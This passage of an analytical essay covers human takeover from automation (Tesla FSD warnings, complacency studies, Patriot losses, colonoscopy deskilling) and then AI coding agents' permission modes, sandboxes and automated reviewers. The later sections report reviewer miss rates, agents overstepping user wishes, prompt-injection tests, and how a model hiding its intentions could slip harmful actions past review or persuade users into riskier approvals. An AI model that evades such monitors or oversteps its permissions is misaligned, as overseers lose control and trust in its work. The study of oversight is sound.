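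A driver who sees fog through the windscreen can't tell how badly it affects the cameras. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Driving experiments suggest that removing the chime made the alert worse, especially for a driver who has stopped watching. Tesla may have had a reason, such as frequent false alarms that taught people to ignore the chime, and NHTSA asks for the studies behind the change.

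The letter also asks Tesla whether 15 public claims about FSD are accurate. In one, a driver asked about texting while using FSD, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A driver who took that advice would be holding a device, which is among the conditions that slow takeovers most.

Tesla's response so far is partly technical. It began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla has also said publicly that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera signals, eliminates the problem with glare, as NHTSA noted when it closed the first phase of the inquiry. The agency didn't know when Tesla had released the warning update or which cars had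 it.

Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on crash details and on how FSD keeps drivers ready to intervene. The agency had not announced a defect finding when it granted the extension. If it finds a defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel would decide whether to force one, as Marquette (2026) explains in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

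Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars can't show how often the warning fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far these cars have driven on FSD in fog or glare. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

The inquiry exposes a gap in the takeover experiments, which nearly always begin with an alarm or an obvious hazard. Let r be the chance that the machine issues a request in time, a the chance that the person answers a request in time, and n the chance that the person notices the problem and takes over without one. The exercise probability is then

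q = ra + (1 − r)n.

If r is 0.9, a is 0.98 and n is 0.2, then q is 0.90. Making every driver answer in time would raise q by about 0.02, while halving the missing requests would raise it by about 0.04. Better alarms and quicker drivers are worth having, but they can't make up for a machine that often doesn't detect its own failures.

### How well would the remedies work?

A map can show a motorway exit kilometres ahead, so there is no reason to give a driver only ten seconds' warning of it, whatever the legal minimum. Ten seconds' warning of a sudden hazard at 130 km/h would require sensors that reliably recognise it from 360 metres away. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors, or cars that send each other hazard warnings, and they don't regard a short takeover time as a goal in itself. Drivers who have more time use some of it to check their mirrors and sit up properly.

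Driver monitoring addresses the driver's condition before the car asks them to take over. A camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the car sounds an alert if they look away for too long or close their eyes. This fits the evidence, because closed eyes and handheld devices are visible and slow people's responses. The car could also adjust its speed to what the camera detects. If its sensors reach 360 metres, slowing from 130 to about 115 km/h would give back the 1.3 seconds that a driver loses by holding a phone. A simpler rule is to ban handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible and show films on a mounted screen, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

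But a camera can't tell whether a driver has understood the scene. The pilots of Flight 447 were awake, at the controls and looking at their instruments, but they didn't understand what was happening. Monitoring can also do harm if the car responds to distraction by switching off its automation. That hands over control when the driver is least ready for it, and the Leeds drivers steered less steadily after these switch-offs than after predictable ones. If the driver is distracted, the car should keep driving while it gets their attention.

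A takeover can be staged so that the driver first goes back to supervising while the car continues to steer and control its speed. Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested this approach in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, comparing drivers who supervised with their hands on the wheel with drivers who only watched. Staging makes sense for a problem that the car predicts but may still be able to handle, such as faint lane markings, because the driver can work out what is happening before having to steer. It is much less useful after a sudden sensor failure, when the car may not be able to keep driving while the driver supervises.

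Of these remedies, a car that can stop by itself relies least on the driver, and it is the only one that covers somebody who is asleep or unconscious. But where the car stops matters. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model 3 that was stationary on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with its driver assistance engaged, when another vehicle hit it from behind, killing the Tesla's driver. A nearly identical crash had killed a driver in Florida a few weeks earlier. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its reports, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), so it isn't clear whether the cars stopped on purpose, by mistake or because of something the drivers did. Whatever the reason, a car stopped in a fast lane is not safe. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more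 fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem of redacted federal records in other cases.

To stop on its own, the car must also detect that it is in trouble, and in the poor-visibility crashes it often didn't. Adding radar could help. Glare and fog largely don't affect it, so it could detect a vehicle that the cameras had missed, and the car could respond to the disagreement by warning the driver or slowing down. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 and relying on cameras alone. NHTSA has since asked the company for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras.

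## Does having a switch make people trust the machine too soon?

Drivers in takeover experiments have usually used the automation for only minutes or hours, while owners use it for years. By the time owners need to take over, they may have stopped watching it or forgotten how to do the task themselves.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories long before it reached cars. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. In a process plant, those tasks are watching the controls and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, but the operator no longer does the routine work that would have maintained that skill.

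When moving a plant to a new setting, an operator who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target, whereas an experienced operator can make the change with a few smooth adjustments. The out-of-practice operator then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own control. They also don't have a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, which isn't possible when an alarm has just gone off.

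Bainbridge also reports a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators wouldn't have. If so, the early record of an optionally crewed system makes the switch look better than it is, because the first crews will probably be the most skilled.

### Why people stop checking

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, induced it in about 20 minutes. Their 40 subjects used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some subjects, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low; for the rest, the share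 alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, subjects whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its misses than subjects whose automation varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. One plausible reason is that checking the gauges takes attention away from steering. People settle on how often to look, and if the automation never gets better or worse, nothing prompts them to reconsider.

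When monitoring was the subjects' only task, they caught the machine's misses very efficiently, however reliable it was. That seems to favour giving the person nothing else to do, but the sessions lasted only 30 minutes. Bainbridge cites earlier research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display where little happens for much longer than that.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Both groups also showed automation bias, in which people follow a machine's bad advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

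A machine that errs once in ten years needs less checking than one that errs every day. But checking less is a mistake in a Level 2 car, because the driver is the only safeguard against hazards the car doesn't recognise.

### A month with partial automation

In its first study of how drivers change as they get used to partly automated cars, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, had ten volunteers drive a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gives these figures, which replaced lower ones after researchers found errors in how they had coded the video.

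*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to 29 drivers. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of motorway driving time that each group spent on distracting tasks such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
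|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| After one update | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| After both updates | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

The first two groups were cautious at first and were less distracted when using Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, but they lost that caution within weeks. The third group never showed this caution, even at the start.

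The evidence of drift in the first two groups comes from very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten drivers in the middle group used Pilot Assist for a total of 0.6 hours. Their 24.7% therefore represents about nine minutes of distraction, which a few drivers eating at the wheel could account for. The third group's figures are more reliable, because its drivers used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours over the month. But the researchers had recruited these drivers for their heavy motorway use, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the other groups' training emphasised its limits. These differences might explain their behaviour.

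The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that drivers may become distracted sooner if they drive a lot on roads where the system works well. If so, the drivers with the most evidence that the car is good are also the least ready for it to fail.

A second study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot sensed whether they were turning the wheel slightly. If they weren't, it showed a reminder, then added increasingly urgent sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

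The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the rate of first reminders rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Around the time of the warnings, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them, and how to stop the warning by nudging the wheel.

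The drivers learned to predict the machine's reminders, so an owner who looked only at the falling number of escalations would wrongly conclude that the drivers were becoming more attentive. Twelve of the 16 lockouts came from one driver, so an average is a poor guide to the person most likely to miss an emergency.

Cameras that track the driver's eyes are harder to fool than a sensor in the wheel, but drivers adapt to them too. Pnina Gershon, who worked on both studies, describes "check behaviors", such as a glance at the road just long enough to prevent an alert. MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026) discusses these behaviors alongside two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system. One driver was searching for navigation information on the car's screen. The other was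 impaired and using a phone, and might well have crashed even without automation.

Many users also misunderstand their own role. CBT News reports an IIHS survey of 600 regular users in which 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The figure was 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three are Level 2 systems, so the differences suggest that design and marketing affect trust, although the brands may also attract different buyers.

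These studies show that many people who can take over from automation stop paying the attention needed to do so. None of them compared the same automation with and without a way to take over, so they can't show that the switch itself makes people careless.

### Lost skill or lost attention?

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested how prolonged use of automation affects pilots' skills. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the computer's map, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation flew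 tended to do worse at these tasks.

So pilots' manual skills may last better than Bainbridge feared. The weak point is understanding what is happening, which is where the crew of Air France Flight 447 failed. The study tested the pilots at only one point in their careers and didn't follow them as their skills changed.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It was on some days and off on others, according to a trial schedule. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without the system before and after its introduction, using the share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

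In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

Other changes might explain the decline in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long each examination took. Advanced adenomas matter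 more to patients, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt, because they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% the doctors had found alone. Earlier randomised trials found that AI raised detection by about 8 points on average, so something may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because working with AI had already made the doctors worse at examinations without it. A trial that randomly assigned when doctors began using AI could distinguish between these explanations.

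Even if the AI did cause the drop, three months is very little time to lose a skill built over decades, and the doctors were still doing 47% of their examinations without AI. A change in attention seems more likely than forgotten technique. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance was probably part of the reason. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected a computer to help.

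Other specialists are less worried. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's result "a reassuring signal".

### The Patriot losses of 2003

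The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically or on an operator's command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified both aircraft as missiles. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to accept its classification of the Tornado.

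John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for the US Army since the 1970s, helped investigate afterwards. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes crews who trusted the automatic mode without question. The Army had trained them to carry out drills quickly but had given them much less practice in judging when the computer might be wrong. Tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this knowledge hadn't become part of how crews worked.

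Overtrust wasn't the only cause. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so the aircraft wasn't broadcasting that it was friendly. But human operators were supposed to catch this kind of failure. The Patriot's operators had the authority to hold fire and a control for doing so, but they lacked the expertise to know when they should, and their training had given them little reason to doubt the machine.

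Hawley's remedy was more experienced crews and training in judgement. That is expensive and hard to justify for a system partly meant to reduce the skill its crews need. Bainbridge had anticipated this too, suggesting that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

### What keeps people ready?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a similar idea in 1996, using the same kind of flight simulation as before. They returned the automated monitoring task to some subjects for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. When the automation resumed, those subjects caught significantly more of its failures than subjects who never got the task back. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss adaptive automation, a broader version in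 which the division of work between person and machine changes during use, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*.

Ten minutes of practice is easy to arrange, and the result is encouraging, but it comes from laboratory sessions rather than years of work. If AI did weaken the Polish doctors' attention, this happened even though they worked without AI about half the time. Practice also has to cover the right skills. A pilot who turns off the autopilot on a clear day practices the hand movements that Casner's pilots had mostly kept, but gets little practice at diagnosing a blocked airspeed probe.

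Simulators can provide that practice, but not for faults nobody has anticipated. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems, and thinks it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

Surprise tests address attention more directly. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then immediately tells staff whether they caught them. Bainbridge warns against deliberately making automation fail more often, because operators will stop trusting it. The airport method avoids this problem by testing the person without making the machine less reliable. It also produces an estimate of the exercise probability.

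Seeing an aid fail can also improve calibration. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people learned to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might. Some people in both groups still followed a wrong diagnosis. This fits the 2010 review's finding that simple practice isn't enough, since people who practice with a working aid mostly learn that it works.

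A machine can also display how confident it is. In a 2013 driving simulator study, Helldin and colleagues showed some drivers how well the car could cope in snow. Those drivers took over faster when they needed to, but spent more time looking away from the road. That is sensible if the display is accurate, but it means drivers are trusting the car's estimate of its own ability instead of its driving. Such an estimate would probably have been wrong too in the crashes that led US regulators to investigate Tesla's poor-visibility warnings.

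Making the override less of a nuisance may help drivers stay involved. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Those with shared steering were 40–48% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free when most drivers would be nervous. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that people hesitate to steer if doing so turns the system off, because they then have to turn it back on. The survey recorded only what owners said they would do, but shared steering is cheap and regulators already allow it.

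People don't always come to prefer the machine, either. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual. She thought that skill mattered to them, partly because it meant they knew they could take over if necessary. The plant probably lost some efficiency, but its operators stayed in practice.

### When the fallback loses its value

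A switch is most likely to weaken people's skill at taking over when the machine seldom needs them to and they get no other practice. A motorist who drives 250 hours a year, in a car that needs the driver to take over once every 1,000 hours, practises once every four years. The navy's frigate crews don't have this problem because they sail their own ships every day.

A more reliable machine can still be worth having, even if people get worse at rescuing it for lack of practice. Suppose a machine needs rescuing every 100 hours and people succeed 90% of the time, so one failure gets through every 1,000 hours. If a new version needs rescuing only every 1,000 hours but people now succeed half the time, one failure gets through every 2,000 hours. Failures are then half as frequent, though the machine needs rescuing only a tenth as often. For a highly trained crew that began by succeeding 99% of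 the time, a fall to 90% would cancel the whole improvement.

The loss also affects the choice to go back to human control altogether. In the ferry example, the crewed mode was worth 60, and running autonomously was worth 53.2 if the crew took over in 30% of the cases where it should. Suppose the owner overestimated the crew and ran the ferry autonomously for several years, and that the crew's skills faded until the crewed mode was worth only 45. Running autonomously is now worth

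0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 45 − 0.7 × 50) = 51.4.

Autonomy is now the better choice by 6.4, even though the machine hasn't improved and the chance that it is reliable is still 0.6. Going back would be worthwhile only if she could restore the crew's skills for less than 8.6.

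## How do the autonomy modes of AI agents work, and do people use them to catch mistakes?

People who write software with an AI agent get plenty of practice at answering permission prompts, but nearly all of it consists of approving harmless commands. The agent may ask for permission dozens or even hundreds of times a day, and according to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. By contrast, a motorist may go years without having to take over from a reliable car, and so gets little practice at it.

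### What each mode allows

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers much the same choice of modes as Claude Code under different names. Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe these settings:

| How the mode works | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans before it edits anything | Plan mode | Read-only preset |
| A person approves most edits, commands and network access | Manual mode | Read-only preset, with the user approving actions as they come up |
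| Edits to the project run freely, and a person approves riskier actions | Accept-edits mode | Auto preset |
| An automated reviewer approves or blocks riskier actions | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Nobody approves anything, and the agent can do only what existing limits allow | Don't-ask mode | Prompts off, sandbox on |
| Almost everything runs without a check | Bypass-permissions mode | Full access |

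In plan mode, Claude Code reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. The user can then change the plan, send it back or approve it. When approving it, the user also chooses whether to review each edit or let auto mode carry out the whole plan.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or their employer has set. It then lets the agent read files and edit the project, and sends most other actions to a second AI model, the automated reviewer. By default, the reviewer blocks many kinds of action, such as mass deletions, changes to live systems and transfers of sensitive data to outsiders. Some of these blocks don't apply if the user explicitly asked for the action. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach.

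Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might bias its decisions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Codex's reviewer gets a fuller transcript, including the agent's visible messages and the results of earlier actions.

Codex and Claude Code use "auto" to mean different things. Codex's Auto preset requires a person's approval before the agent leaves the project folder or uses the network, while in Claude Code's auto mode another model decides whether to approve actions. Someone who confuses the two may expect a prompt that never comes, much like a pilot who is wrong about which autopilot mode is on.

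### Permission and reach

A mode determines which actions an agent must ask permission for, while a sandbox limits what the agent can reach, usually by having the operating system block access to the network and to files outside the project. If a sandboxed agent tries to upload a file, the upload fails unless someone has allowed network access.

Codex runs in a sandbox by default and needs approval only for actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody in manual mode. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, so people had to step in only three times.

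The sandbox removed 93% of the questions before any reviewer had to answer them. It also applies the same limits every time, whereas a tired person or an AI model may judge the same command differently from one time to the next. But a sandbox doesn't separate useful uploads from harmful ones, so people have to loosen its limits for some legitimate work. It also doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent with permission to edit a project can wreck that project, although programmers can usually restore an earlier version.

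Claude Code also has a sandbox, which works independently of the modes. Claude Code's permission rules are similarly firm because, according to Anthropic, the program enforces them and the model can't change them. An instruction given in conversation is weaker. If a user tells Claude not to publish anything yet, the automated reviewer will block attempts to publish, but it can lose the instruction when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A permission rule against publishing isn't lost this way.

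### How control returns to the person

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Users can't change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action Claude Code asks about. Codex instead ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

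This is the agent's equivalent of a car's takeover request, but it gives people much more time to respond. A Level 3 driver may have ten seconds, while a developer can think for an hour because the action stays blocked.

One of Claude Code's approval prompts has a time limit. If the agent tries to delete something critical in auto mode, such as the user's entire home folder, Claude Code asks for approval in the terminal and starts a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with something else. After three unanswered prompts of this kind, it refuses further critical deletions without asking. Leaving the files alone is a simpler fallback than a car's, since a car that gets no answer has to find somewhere safe to stop, which can be difficult.

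Claude Code decides when to ask the user to step in by counting the commands its reviewer blocks. This works if an agent keeps trying things that the reviewer recognises as dangerous. But if the reviewer wrongly approves a command, there is no block to count, and the user isn't alerted. Similarly, an automated car that fails to notice fog won't ask its driver to take over because of it.

### Five roles for the user

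*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role that remains for the user. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has less autonomy than a simple one that runs unsupervised in the background.

| User's role | What the user does | Closest modes |
|---|---|---|
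| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | None of those above; closer to autocompletion |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part | Plan mode, if the user rewrites the plan |
| Consultant | Gives feedback on the agent's plans and work | Plan mode, if the user sends the plan back |
| Approver | Signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Manual mode; Codex's Auto preset |
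| Observer | Watches, and can only shut the agent down | Bypass-permissions mode; full access |

Claude Code's modes only loosely match the user roles that Feng and colleagues describe. In manual mode, nearly every action counts as consequential, so the user has much more to do than their approver. Someone running Claude Code without checks can still interrupt and redirect it, while their observer can only shut the agent off in an emergency.

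Automated reviewers are harder to classify. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. The user can be another AI system, but a reviewer doesn't make the request, so it doesn't count as the user. In auto mode, a model checks the riskier actions, and the person's role is close to an observer's. A company could truthfully say that all its agents' risky actions are reviewed, even if its staff see almost none of them.

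Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers as an open problem. They also ask how to detect a misaligned agent that gradually persuades inattentive users to approve riskier actions. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating companies' own agents, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But a Claude Code user can change levels by pressing Shift+Tab, so a certificate would have little effect unless an administrator had locked the higher modes.

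### What people do with the prompts

Claude Code still started in Manual mode when Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how its use changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

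Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible and somewhat reassuring, but the evidence is mixed. People who disliked the agent presumably gave up long before their 750th session, so automatic approval may have risen partly because they left. Users also seem to interrupt mostly to steer the agent. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

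People can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually has three or four sessions open at the same time. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

Claude also stops to ask questions. In the February study, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so it probably removes some of this oversight along with the prompts.

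By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's March account. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. Codex's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to boredom, approved 99.1% of requests. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would then approve 99.9% of prompts. If users reject 30 in every 1,000, at most one of those rejections stops a dangerous command, and the other 29 have different reasons, such as wanting another approach. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous commands people catch.

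People's settings are better evidence that many avoid reviewing agents' actions. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass-permissions mode, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. Many people who were nominally in Manual mode therefore never saw a prompt for some of the most powerful commands.

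### An experiment with planted commands

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

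| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%) and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). If every command had needed approval from both, 110 would still have got through, only six fewer than with the reviewer alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands the reviewer missed, below their overall rate, so they were a poor backup.

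Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate didn't change. The decline looks like automation complacency, although it may be partly an artefact if the fastest clickers tended to see the planted command later. Fatigue accounts for little of the overall failure, and shorter sessions alone wouldn't fix it, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on.

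There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that approving a command in a test environment was harmless. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take extra care.

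The experiment also measured people clicking through a long series of prompts, so it is much weaker evidence about an engineer carefully checking ten commands before changing a live database. A reviewer also has to allow harmless commands, since one that blocked everything would score 100% on catching dangerous ones. In Anthropic's March tests, the automated reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so it wasn't catching dangerous ones by blocking nearly everything.

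Developers working on their own systems would probably catch more than the testers' 13.6%. But to match the reviewer, they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did, and nothing in the usage data suggests that people who approve actions out of habit come close.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and some switch to manual approval for their most dangerous work, so manual sessions could contain more harm even if people were the better reviewers. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

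### How often do automated reviewers err?

Automated reviewers make mistakes too, and how many depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Reviewer | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands, August 2026 | Claude Code | 11% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, March 2026 | Claude Code | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, March 2026 | Claude Code | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Claude Code | 7% |
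| Artificial cases of an agent overstepping, April 2026 | Codex | 9.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure because the cases came from real work at Anthropic, where an agent trying to be helpful had gone beyond what the user wanted. It is also the least precise, since about nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the model behind the reviewer and strengthened the reviewer against the attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, so the current rate may be lower.

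In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action.

The 17% miss rate was partly the result of a choice to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's reviewer first runs a quick filter, then looks more carefully at whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the real dangerous actions, but it also flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

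Having a person decide the cases on which the two stages disagree would add about 810 prompts for every 10,000 harmless actions. If people caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions among these cases, as the testers did, the miss rate would fall only from 17% to about 15.6%. The extra prompts might also make people less careful with the others.

Blocks in real use are also hard to interpret. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work", but the figure could be much the same if nearly every block were a mistake. If each harmless action had a 0.4% chance of being blocked, 9.5% of sessions with 25 such actions would include a block. Someone would have to check a sample of the blocks to know how useful they are.

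Prompt injection is a different threat, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 720 such attacks, and none succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Without a reviewer, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves provided nearly all the resistance. Codex's reviewer made more of a difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published these results.

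Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer isn't a defence against a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look benign, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

### A new default

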